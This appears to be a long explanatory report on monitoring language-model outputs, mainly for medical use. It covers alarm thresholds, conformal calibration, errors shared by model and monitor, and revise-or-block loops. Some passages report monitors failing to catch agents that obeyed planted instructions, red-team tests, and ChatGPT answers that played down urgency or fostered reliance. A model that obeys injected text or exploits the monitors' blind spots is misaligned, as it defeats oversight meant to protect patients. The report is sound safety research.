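Trusted Contact lets an adult ChatGPT user name another adult, who has to accept the role in advance. If the automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then look at the case, which OpenAI aims to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a short message without details of the chat. OpenAI does not report in its announcement how many alarms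 the reviewers confirm or how many users at risk the system misses.

Sona sends its alerts to clinicians, who assess the risk by phone. Glasner and colleagues followed 650 participants for 30 days in 2026. Sona raised 284 alerts about 172 people. Of these alerts, 50 came from conversations and the rest from a depression questionnaire. The clinicians began trying to contact people 11.5 minutes after an alert on average, but reached only 73 of the 172 (42.4%).

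## Turning a signal into an alarm

Someone has to decide how low a signal may fall before it triggers an alarm. The hospital in the apixaban case used an arbitrary threshold of 0.5. A score of 0.5 from an LLM judge does not necessarily mean that half of such statements are wrong, and a hospital that guesses a threshold cannot know how many false alarms to expect. Statistical methods can set the threshold from labelled examples, with a guarantee on the error rate, but the guarantee depends on conditions that are easy to break in practice.

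### The alarm rule

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* describes a simple rule for checking text while a model is still writing it. After each step t, the monitor computes a signal sₜ, such as the estimated probability that the output is safe. A step may be a word fragment, a line of reasoning or a whole reply in a conversation. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step where:

sₜ < λ

Here λ (lambda) is the threshold, which is the same at every step. Suppose λ is 0.4 and a draft's signal is 0.93, 0.88, 0.35, 0.90 over four steps. The alarm goes off at the third step, and the later rise does not cancel it. Whether an output triggers an alarm therefore depends only on its lowest signal value.

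Three measures describe how well the rule works:

- **False alarm risk** is the probability that a sound output triggers an alarm at any step.
- **Missed detection risk** is the probability that a faulty output never triggers one. It equals 1 minus the sensitivity.
- **Detection delay** is the average share of the output that the model has already produced when a correct alarm goes off. An alarm at step three of four is a delay of 75%.

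The delay is measured only on the errors that the monitor catches, so a monitor that catches a few obvious errors early can have a short delay and still miss most errors. Raising λ produces more alarms, so there are fewer misses but more false alarms. Reducing both misses and false alarms requires a better signal.

Long outputs are more prone to false alarms because they get more checks, and one low score is enough to trigger an alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that if each check has a 5% false alarm rate and the checks are independent, ten checks produce at least one false alarm in 40% of sound cases, and twenty checks in 64%. Checks on the same text are rarely independent, so the real figure is probably lower. A hospital that wants false alarms on at most 5% of its summaries still has to calibrate on whole summaries rather than individual sentences.

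### Choosing the threshold from labelled examples

The usual method is *conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced for machine learning models in general. To limit false alarms, the hospital collects n outputs that experts have judged sound and runs the monitor on them. It then chooses the largest λ for which:

n/(n+1) × R(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ ε

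R(λ) is the false alarm rate observed on the n examples, and ε is the target. With 99 sound summaries and a target of 5%, if k of the summaries trigger an alarm, the condition becomes:

99/100 × k/99 + 1/100 = (k + 1)/100 ≤ 0.05

So k can be at most 4. To find the threshold, the hospital takes the lowest signal from each of the 99 summaries and sorts these values. Suppose the six smallest are 0.11, 0.19, 0.24, 0.31, 0.38 and 0.42. The threshold is 0.38, since exactly four values lie below it. A threshold of 0.42 would cause a fifth false alarm and raise the left side to 6%.

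The next sound summary brings the total to 100. If it comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It triggers a false alarm only if it is among the five lowest, which has a 5 in 100 chance. The extra 1/(n+1) in the formula allows for this unseen summary by counting it as a false alarm in advance.

The argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration examples and the new output were equally likely to have come in any order. It also requires that raising the threshold can only add alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this second condition, the real error rate can be close to the maximum possible, whatever the target. Monitors with two thresholds need particular care because calibrating only one can break the guarantee. Bedi and colleagues found this with their omission check, which has one threshold for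 importance and one for coverage, so they calibrate the two together.

A hospital can use the same formula to limit misses. It runs the monitor on faulty outputs and chooses the *smallest* threshold that keeps the share of misses within the target. Finding enough faulty outputs is difficult. With fewer than 19 examples, 1/(n+1) alone is more than 5%, so no useful threshold can meet a 5% target. If 2% of outputs are faulty, experts would have to check about 950 to find 19. With only 19 examples, the threshold must be high enough to catch them all, including the least obvious, so it is likely to cause many false alarms. In the mathematics tests in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, a low limit on misses led to a high false alarm rate.

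### An average guarantee and a stricter one

The 5% in this example is an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have collected, but the hospital has only one. If the 99 summaries in that set happened to score unusually well, the threshold will be too high and ordinary summaries will trigger too many alarms. According to a formula that Gao gives, with 99 examples and four false alarms allowed, about 44% of calibration sets lead to a threshold whose actual false alarm rate is above 5%.

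A *high-probability guarantee* is stricter and keeps the true false-alarm rate within the target for, say, 95% of the calibration sets that the hospital might have drawn. It allows fewer false alarms during calibration, in case the hospital drew an unlucky set. The table compares the two guarantees for a 5% target, using Gao's formula for the stricter one.

| Sound examples | False alarms allowed, average guarantee | False alarms allowed, 95% confidence |
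|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | No threshold qualifies |
| 59 | 2 | 0 |
| 99 | 4 | 1 |
| 372 | 17 | 11 |

The number of examples needed also depends on the statistical bound. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) describes a simple bound that subtracts a safety margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from the target, where δ is the accepted chance of failure and n is the number of examples. With a 5% target and 95% confidence, any threshold would need about 600 examples to qualify, ten times as many as in the table. The paper includes this bound mainly as an illustration and recommends a tighter one.

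*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* suggests the stricter guarantee where a single violation has serious consequences and there are enough examples. For a hospital limiting false alarms, the average guarantee may often be adequate, because a false alarm rate of 7% instead of 5% wastes time but harms no one directly. The hospital has a better reason to insist on the stricter guarantee if it is limiting misses.

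### A kept promise can still leave many misses

The same paper tested both guarantees on step-by-step mathematics solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral 7B. Both kept false alarms within their limits, and the average version caught more wrong solutions because its threshold was less conservative. The alarms came about halfway through a solution. The paper also tested two versions of a more elaborate monitor, the e-valuator, which trains a separate model for each step to weigh the evidence so far. It caught more errors in some tests, but later in the text. With Mistral, one version also exceeded false alarm limits of 5% and 10%. A single threshold therefore worked surprisingly well, although it doesn't account for scores that normally rise or fall as a text gets longer.

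The researchers then used *red teaming* conversations, in which people deliberately try to provoke a model into harmful replies, with Llama Guard's scores as the signal. False alarms again stayed within the target, but sensitivity remained below 0.8. Calibration only sets the threshold for an alarm, so if harmful and harmless conversations receive similar scores, no threshold works well.

Gao found a more extreme case with AI agents that encountered malicious instructions hidden in the data they were reading. A probe used the agent's activations to predict whether the agent would carry out the instructions. The probe had a high AUROC of 0.92, but with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed in at least one of ten attempts. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that would produce more alarms than a hospital could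 handle. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for the sensitivity at a false alarm rate the hospital can tolerate.

### When errors are rare

Suppose a model writes 10,000 outputs, of which 2% are faulty, and a monitor checks them with a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. This monitor is better than many of those described so far.

| | Faulty outputs | Sound outputs |
|---|---|---|
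| Alarm | 180 | 490 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,310 |

The positive predictive value is 180/(180 + 490), or about 27%. Nearly three out of four alarms are false, even though the monitor flags only 5% of sound outputs, because sound outputs outnumber faulty ones 49 to 1.

A monitor can be useful even if its positive predictive value is low. If reviewing an alarm takes three minutes, reviewers spend 33.5 hours on the 670 alarms, including 24.5 hours on outputs with nothing wrong. Spending three minutes on every output would take 500 hours. By reviewing only the 6.7% of outputs that raise alarms, they see 90% of the faulty ones.

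The figures change with the model and the threshold:

| | Correct alarms | False alarms | Misses | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 180 | 490 | 20 | 27% |
| Better model: 0.5% of outputs faulty | 45 | about 498 | 5 | 8% |
| Lower threshold: 1% false alarm rate, 70% sensitivity | 140 | 98 | 60 | 59% |

A better model makes patients safer, but reviewers still have almost as many alarms to check, and only one in twelve is correct. Lowering the threshold cuts their work by almost two-thirds but triples the number of misses. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a miss could harm a patient.

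The number of faulty outputs stopped also depends on the reviewers. *Alert fatigue* is the tendency to pay less attention to alarms after many false ones. A pharmacist who has dismissed eleven false alarms in a row may dismiss the twelfth without opening the chart. If the reviewers in the original case dismiss one in five correct alarms, they stop 144 faulty outputs instead of 180, and the whole system's sensitivity drops from 90% to 72%. A monitor with a lower threshold and a sensitivity of 80% would stop more faulty outputs if its reviewers acted on every correct alarm. The statistical guarantee applies only to whether the alarm goes off, not to how reviewers respond.

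The number of flags per document matters too. Bedi and colleagues set their hallucination check so that at most 15% of medical summaries would contain an unflagged hallucination. On five collections of texts, the actual figure was between 5.7% and 12.8%. For discharge summaries from one hospital, this meant flagging about 8 of the 36 sentences in each, most of which contained no hallucination. A doctor with ten discharges that day would have about 80 sentences to check.

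Bedi and colleagues recommend a strict target where missed content could do harm, as in a discharge medication plan, and a looser one where a later reader will check the source anyway. They also suggest calibrating several scoring models to the same target and choosing the one that flags the fewest sentences.

### When new outputs differ from the calibration set

The ranking argument relies on the next summary being equally likely to take any place among the 100. If the hospital opens a geriatric ward, where patients have longer and messier records, the monitor may give even sound summaries of these records lower scores, so that more than 5 in 100 fall below 0.38. The formula would not reveal this, because the calibration set has not changed.

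This can happen even when the patients stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the same models and kinds of questions and varied only *temperature*, which controls how far a model spreads its probability over different answers, and *quantization*, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. They used a related method that produces a set of possible answers, which should include the correct one 90% of the time. With eight small models on one difficult set of questions, it did so 90.2% of the time when calibrated with the same settings used in testing, but only 63.9% of the time on average when calibrated with other settings. The effect varied widely between models and question sets, and in some cases the method became too cautious instead. An IT department that compresses a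 model to fit on cheaper hardware can therefore invalidate a threshold without changing the monitor.

Changes in the task or the source of the text have similar effects:

- *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) moved a threshold from arithmetic to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The error rate was 14.8%, against a target of 5%.
- *ConformalGuard* (2026) calibrated an email filter on legitimate messages from one collection and tested it on those from another. It wrongly flagged 2.1% of them, against a target of 1%.
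- In Gao's agent tests, thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced 18.7% to 20.0% on new tasks. If the new tasks had resembled the old ones, the probability of a rate that high would have been about 0.2%.
- A kidney disease model in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), which is not a language model, should have included the correct result 90% of the time. On a different population of patients, it did so only 22% to 25% of the time.

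*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found the same weakness in a method for filtering false claims out of a model's answers.

A guarantee that holds on average can also fail for a particular group. One of Gao's monitors had a false alarm rate of 2.7% across all tasks but 14.3% on tasks in Slack. The Slack rate reflects only two false alarms, but the same pattern on a larger scale in a hospital could give one ward most of the false alarms.

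The basic remedy is to recalibrate with fresh local examples after any change to the model, its settings, the prompt or the patients, but the hospital has to notice the change first. Doula and Mühlhäuser also tested a more cautious approach, which calibrates separately for every setting that might be used and keeps the most conservative threshold. When the goal is to limit false alarms, that would be the lowest threshold, which leads to more misses.

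### A running cap in one hospital

Some hospitals change their model so often that any calibration set soon goes out of date. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) presents a method for this situation. Its motivating example is a regional hospital that runs its own question-answering model and retrains it every week on local cases. The hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail a rule-based check of doses, contraindications and guideline citations. This limit applies to this hospital's answers alone and must hold at every moment, not just on average over a quarter.

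This cap applies to the errors that get through, not to false alarms. Of the 10,000 outputs, 9,330 passed without an alarm, and 20 of those (0.2%) were faulty.

The method needs a score for how uncertain the model is about each answer. In the main tests, the researchers had the model answer each question five times and based the score on the share of answers that agreed. They then set 15 candidate thresholds, from strict to lenient. The hospital releases an answer only if its uncertainty is at or below the current threshold.

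To decide which thresholds are safe, the program keeps a kind of betting account for each one, starting at 1. Every answer that the threshold would release changes the account:

new balance = old balance × (1 − b × (F − α))

F is 1 if the answer fails the check and 0 if it passes, α is the cap, and b is the size of the bet, which the program sets from earlier results. A pass increases the balance and a failure reduces it. If the true failure rate is at or above the cap, the balance cannot be expected to grow, and by a theorem called Ville's inequality, it has at most a 1 in 150 chance of ever reaching 150. In the tests, a threshold counted as certified once the balance in its account reached 150. The program uses the most lenient certified threshold and releases nothing until it has one.

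With a cap of 5% and no failures so far, the published formula for b gives about 0.055. Each pass multiplies the balance by about 1.0028, and a failure would undo about 20 passes. A threshold's balance therefore needs roughly 1,800 passes without a failure to reach 150. Labelled answers from before the launch can count towards that total, but a small hospital might still wait a long time for its first certified threshold.

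The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The program fixes the model and the score before it learns whether the next answer passes.
- More uncertain answers fail at least as often as less uncertain ones.
- A threshold that was safe stays safe, or gets worse only slowly. After a sharp decline, the program has to restart its accounts.
- The check is right. An answer that passes the dose rules but misreads the patient's symptoms counts as a success.

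Even then, the failure rate can exceed the 5% cap. Khosravi and Huo prove that it stays below the cap plus a margin, with a probability of at least 80% under their settings. The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of released answers, so halving it takes about four times as many answers.

The method was tested on exam questions and similar benchmarks, not in a hospital. Across 480 simulated streams of answers, covering eight benchmarks and six caps on the failure rate, the failure rate never exceeded the cap. Ordinary conformal risk control also stayed within the cap, but it released no answers in 26 of the 48 combinations of benchmark and cap. Simpler methods that adjust the threshold as they go released more answers but often exceeded the cap.

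At the 5% cap in the hospital's contract, however, the new method released answers on only one benchmark, GSM8K, where the model already got 95% of the problems right. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, the model got 31.5% wrong, and the method released nothing until the cap reached 15%, so the hospital would have received no answers from a model like this one. At 20%, the method released 39.4% of the answers, of which 11.4% were wrong. The models were small, and a stronger one would need less filtering.

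Early answers are also less protected than the contract requires. Khosravi and Huo began counting violations only after the first 500 released answers, although they describe an early cluster of failures as a breach. In a test on mathematics problems with a model that kept training, the cap on the failure rate was 40%, but the running rate reached 57.7% in at least one run after those 500 answers. This did not count as a violation because it was within the margin.

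The method is most useful when checking is slow. If a program can test a dose in a fraction of a second, the hospital can test every answer before release and hold back the failures, without needing a betting account. If a pharmacist checks the answer and gives a verdict the next day, the hospital has to decide whether to release it before knowing the verdict. Khosravi and Huo allow for late verdicts and for checking only a random sample of answers. But when they checked a tenth of the answers in one mathematics test, the first certified threshold came after about 705 answers instead of 70, and the failure rate exceeded the limit in 6 of 20 runs instead of 1.

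## Errors that monitors miss

Even a well-chosen threshold misses false statements that score as high as true ones. Catching them requires information that the monitor lacks.

### Mistakes that the model and the monitor share

Suppose a model makes an error in 2% of its outputs, and the hospital's tests found that the monitor misses 10% of errors. If that rate holds for this model, 20 in 10,000 outputs contain an error that the monitor misses. But the hospital may have measured the rate on another model's errors, or on errors that testers planted. If the monitor misses 40% of this model's errors, the number rises to 80 in 10,000. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends directly measuring the overlap between the model's errors and the monitor's.

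Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the first and second models accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If p₁ is 10%, p₂ is 5% and the errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both models. If the second model accepts only false claims that the first also accepts, 5% get past both, ten times as many.

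A common precaution is to choose a monitor from a different developer than the model it checks. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models, reading each model's verdict from its activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The share of false claims accepted by both models ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a hospital learns more from testing a pair than from checking who made the models.

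Other comparisons found many shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so using better models may not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

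In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. But some items were ambiguous, and the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

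*ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 32 real medical cases, nearly all with an X-ray or scan. All seven failed 11 of the cases. On one hip X-ray they all missed the same second fracture, so a second opinion from another vendor's system would not have found it. Doctors had picked cases they expected the models to fail, so the failure rate is a poor guide to ordinary practice.

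Some errors that models appear to share are mistakes in the answer key. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical test questions that all twelve of its models missed. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed these questions and judged the official answers to 65 of them wrong, outdated or ambiguous. The overlap between models' errors also varies by task. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% when they checked research tasks and 20.6% for coding tasks.

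New evidence helps a monitor more than extra votes do. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) re-examined medical questions on which all eight sampled answers had agreed. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Showing it documents with evidence against its answer changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the worst judge with access to the source scored 0.775 on one test, while the best judge without it scored 0.587, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A monitor that reads the pharmacy's dispensing log may therefore catch a wrong dose that a more capable monitor reading only the draft would miss.

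### Do clinicians and models fail on the same patients?

A clinician brings different knowledge, but may still find the same cases difficult. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that each hospital measure this before it adopts a model. Clinicians first record their diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. The model then works from the same information, and reviewers score both against a reference standard. In an invented example with 1,000 cases, the results are:

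| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

Of the 1,000 cases, the clinicians get 95 wrong and the model gets 75 wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong in about 7 cases (0.095 × 0.075 × 1,000), but they are both wrong in 15. The model is right in 84% of the cases that the clinicians get wrong, which is less than a hospital would expect from its overall accuracy of 92.5%.

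Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance, with a stricter limit for cases that could cause serious harm. Applying this limit requires a very large audit. They calculate that a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. With 1,000 cases, a hospital can therefore detect a large overlap in errors but can seldom rule out a moderate one. The proposal is conceptual, and they know of no hospital that has published such an audit.

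Some evidence suggests that clinicians add information. Amoei and colleagues cite a study of 2,133 written cases that found physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than models' errors did from each other. This advantage can disappear if the clinician or the model sees the other's answer first. In a trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, the model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. They recommend that clinicians judge before the model or in parallel with it, and that a second, independent clinician settle disagreements.

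### Facts the patient never mentioned

A woman asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen she can take for back pain. The chatbot gives the standard dose and warns about stomach ulcers and kidney disease. She is seven months pregnant but has not said so, and ibuprofen at that stage can harm the baby's kidneys and circulation. The dose matches the reference books, and the model would probably give the same response if sampled repeatedly, so neither a fact check nor semantic entropy would flag the answer.

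A monitor can act if the patient mentions the pregnancy. In an example from *CareGuardAI*, a patient says she is six months pregnant and asks about aspirin. The system's controller rules out recommending a drug, and the chatbot refers her to an obstetrician or midwife. If she had not mentioned the pregnancy, the controller could not have taken it into account.

Sometimes the missing fact is in an earlier conversation. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected 15,555 health conversations from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An LLM judge first rated the answers by themselves. Where earlier conversations revealed something about the user's health, the judge rated the answers again with that information. About one in four conversations that had seemed low-risk were then rated high-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed most,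 since a workout plan that suits most people can injure someone who has just had surgery.

The second rating covered 5,657 conversations from 427 users, a riskier group than average, and the judge was not a clinician. The one-in-four figure is therefore a rough estimate for users with a known history. A monitor could also use such histories, but the company would have to keep more of its users' health information.

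If the history also lacks the missing information, someone has to ask the patient. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that questions the patient before the chatbot answers. It uses a database of medical relationships to list the answers that fit the patient's message, asks about facts that would distinguish them, and gives the replies to the chatbot. Across five models, the correct diagnosis came first in 57.7% to 71.1% of cases with these questions, and in at most 11.0% without them.

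The gain would be smaller in practice, because the researchers had deliberately withheld symptoms that the questions could recover. *MedClarify* (2026) gives a more modest estimate of the effect of missing key information, reporting that it raised diagnostic errors by up to 10 to 15 percentage points. Questions can also increase errors. In a second test by Abbasian and colleagues, about which foods were safe for people with particular conditions, the questions reduced the number of unsafe foods that Claude Opus 4.8 approved from 42 to 6 out of 186, but increased the number for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 5 to 26.

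Telling a model to ask more questions can make its diagnoses worse, as happened in an earlier experiment cited in *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026). *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that a model will not ask for information if it cannot tell that the information is missing. For well-known dangers, the software can follow a fixed rule, such as asking about pregnancy before any advice on medicines, whether or not the model would ask. Such a rule covers only the facts that someone thought to include.

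A model can give unsafe advice even when the question mentions pregnancy. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) describes a reply to a question about sciatica in pregnancy. The reply accepted the patient's explanation and did not mention that the back pain might be preterm labour. A midwife would probably have asked whether the pain came in waves.

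### Harm that appears later or adds up

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a cough five times in three months. Each time, it replies that most coughs clear up within a few weeks and that a doctor should look at one that persists. The person treats each reply as permission to wait a little longer, and a doctor finds the lung cancer three months late. A reviewer who saw only one of the replies would probably approve it.

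Small risks also add up for frequent users. If 0.2% of answers contain a serious error that the monitor misses, a person who asks 100 questions has about an 18% chance of receiving at least one (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰), assuming the errors are independent. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, the judge rated 21% to 26% of health conversations high-risk, depending on the country, but 52% to 62% of the users who had health conversations had at least one that it rated high-risk.

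One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations to see what had gone wrong. In 56, ChatGPT answered without referring the user to a professional or played down how urgent the problem was. In a quarter, it encouraged unhealthy behaviour or reliance on the chatbot. Dependence is hard to see in a single reply, because comforting a lonely person once may be kind, but doing so for months may be harmful if it replaces friends or a therapist.

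The study measured risk but did not track users' outcomes, so it cannot show how many came to harm. That would take data such as later diagnoses, hospital admissions and the time between the first mention of a symptom and a visit to a doctor. Researchers would also need a comparison group, since people who ask about symptoms are more likely to be ill already. To detect dependence, a service could ask users every few weeks whether they have put off seeing a doctor or are seeing less of other people. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compare the task to *pharmacovigilance*, the mandatory monitoring of medicines after approval, and say that health advice from language models has no equivalent.

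### Groups and languages with few examples

Suppose a hospital's monitor misses 8% of the errors in English text and 48% of those in Bengali text. If 5% of all errors are in Bengali and the rest are in English, the overall miss rate is 10%, which could seem acceptable to someone who hasn't seen the rate for Bengali.

In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect wrong answers that four open-weight models gave to factual questions in five languages. On questions about capitals, a probe trained and tested on English had an average AUROC of 0.80. The same probe scored about 0.52 on Urdu answers, barely better than guessing. The models' own accuracy was about two-thirds lower in Urdu than in English, so the probe performed worse in the language where the models made more errors.

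Training the probe on all five languages raised its score for Urdu to 0.67, close to the 0.70 of a probe trained on Urdu alone. The probe had therefore been weak in Urdu largely because it lacked Urdu examples. The questions were simple, and a probe for medical advice might need many more examples.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards in other languages tended to lag only slightly behind those in English. High sensitivity can be misleading. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), several classifiers caught all or nearly all of the callers at risk, but only because they flagged almost every call. Translating the calls into English preserved performance, which may help services that have few Arabic examples.

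Checking for errors only by age, sex and language can miss those affecting the group at greatest risk. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) examined predictions of Alzheimer's progression from models other than language models. The prediction ranges met their coverage target on average for demographic groups, but fell short by an average of 6.1 percentage points for patients at high clinical risk.

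Setting a separate threshold for each group of questions can help keep errors within a limit, but the model may answer fewer questions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) grouped science questions by difficulty and allowed at most 10% of released answers to be wrong. One model exceeded this limit in 11% of trials with a single threshold and in none with separate thresholds, but the share of questions it answered fell from 84.9% to 47.8%. When the mix of easy and hard questions changed, using a single threshold led to errors above the limit in up to 47% of trials.

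Setting such thresholds requires examples from each group, labelled by reviewers who can judge them. A Bengali-speaking nurse may notice that a translated instruction means "take with food" in one district and something else in another. If English-speaking doctors calibrated the monitor, their labels would not include that error.

### When an imperfect monitor still reduces harm

A monitor that misses many errors can still be useful. If 2% of a model's outputs contain an error, a monitor that misses 40% of those errors still reduces the share of outputs with an unflagged error to 0.8%. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a language model had written. Two reviews by that same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by another company's model raised this to 56.7%.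 Two reviews by the outside model did about as well, so the gain may have come from that model being better at reviewing rather than from its being different.

Some checks avoid shared errors altogether. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes a robot that carries out a plan from GPT-4 only if a separate program confirms that the plan follows the rules and reaches the goal. No invalid plan gets through, however often GPT-4 is wrong. Similarly, a correct dose rule with correct inputs catches every error that the rule describes, but only those errors.

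Whether a monitor reduces harm overall depends on how carefully people check the text it doesn't flag. Suppose a model makes 200 errors, and doctors who read everything catch 70% of them. Without a monitor, 60 errors reach patients. A monitor that misses 40% flags 120 errors, which the doctors correct, and leaves 80. If the doctors still catch 70% of those, only 24 reach patients. If they stop reading unflagged text, which automation bias makes more likely, all 80 reach patients, 20 more than without the monitor. In this example, the monitor helps only if the doctors catch more than a quarter of the errors it misses. That may be difficult if those are the errors doctors tend to overlook.

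The hospital also has to avoid using the monitor as a reason to give the model riskier work. If it moves the model to a task where 5% of outputs contain an error, and the monitor still misses 40% of those errors, 2% of outputs will contain an unflagged error, which is the same rate as on the original task without a monitor.

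## Correcting an output automatically

When an alarm goes off, the software can hold the output back, repair it or pass it on. For the discharge summary with the wrong apixaban dose, the main options are:

| Response | In the apixaban case | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block the output | The patient's doctor gets no summary | The correct parts are lost too |
| Send a fixed message | The doctor reads "Medication list not yet verified, please call the ward pharmacy" | The message cannot adapt to the case |
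| Edit the faulty statement | The software changes 5 mg to 2.5 mg and leaves the rest alone | The monitor must have found the right passage and the right value |
| Regenerate with the criticism attached | The model rewrites the summary, knowing that the dose conflicts with the medication list | The new draft may contain new errors |
| Pass it to a stronger model or a person | A pharmacist compares the draft with the list | This takes time and costs more |

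How to correct an output depends partly on what the monitor found. A check against the record can flag a wrong dose and supply the correct one. Semantic entropy shows only that the model's answers vary, so it doesn't give the model the information it needs to correct them. A fixed message should at least tell people where to get help.

### The release, revise or block loop

Most automatic systems combine several of these responses in a loop:

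```
draft = generate(input)
retries = 0
repeat:
    problems = check(draft, input)
    if there are no problems:
        release the draft and stop
    if retries = 3:
        block the draft, send a fixed message,
        alert a person and stop
    draft = revise(draft, problems, input)
    retries = retries + 1
```

The retry limit saves time and limits how many chances the monitor has to pass a faulty draft. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of faulty drafts, and the model cannot get a particular answer right. With three retries, the monitor checks up to four faulty drafts. If its misses are independent, the chance that it passes one of them is 34% (1 − 0.9⁴).

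A revision can also pass the check without fixing the problem. If the model deletes the apixaban sentence, the record may support every remaining statement, but the summary no longer gives a dose. So the loop also has to check each revision for omissions.

### CareGuardAI: questions first, then two scores

*CareGuardAI* applies this loop to patients' questions, but much of its work happens before there is a draft to check:

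1. **Screen.** A small model sorts the question into one of six risk categories, such as a request for a prescription. If important facts are missing, it asks multiple-choice questions about matters such as age, pregnancy and the severity of symptoms.
2. **Guide.** Fixed rules turn the category and the patient's replies into instructions, such as "do not prescribe". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes the answer under these instructions.
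3. **Score.** Llama 3.1 8B rates the answer from 1 to 5 for safety risk and, separately, for hallucination risk. The hallucination score is the higher of two ratings, one for false facts and one for faulty reasoning.
4. **Release, revise or block.** If either score is above the limit of 2, the system returns the criticism to GPT-4o-mini for up to three revisions. If these fail, it blocks the answer and advises the patient to see a professional.

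The paper's pseudocode differs slightly from this description. It returns the third revision without scoring it and refers the case to a fallback procedure.

The system met both limits far more often than GPT-4o-mini did alone:

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-4o-mini alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatientSafeBench | 466 | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| MedSafetyBench | 450 | 86.7% | 99.8% |
| MedHallu | 200 | 60% | 99.5% |

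These release rates are weak evidence of safety, because the scores used to decide whether to release an answer also define success. A judge that gave every answer a 1 would produce a 100% release rate. The paper also reports that no answer was "safe but hallucinated", but this means only that the judge gave no answer that combination of scores.

The judges' results give reason for caution. On MedHallu, the hallucination judge had an AUROC of 0.77 for telling true answers from false ones, and it was less likely to catch plausible errors. On MedSafetyBench, the safety judge's published average score of 1.98 implies that about 97% of answers scored exactly 2, the highest score allowed. A slightly stricter judge might have blocked nearly all of them.

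The paper reports no ratings by clinicians and leaves clinician labeling of safe and unsafe outputs to future work. One test, which did not use the two scores, counted violations such as diagnosing a patient or prescribing a drug. The screening and instructions reduced these from 19.7% of answers to 2.8%. Since the instructions forbid many of these actions, the result mainly shows that GPT-4o-mini followed its instructions.

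An *ablation*, a test that removes one part of a system at a time, gave these results on MedHallu:

| Version | Both scores 2 or lower | Revised | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
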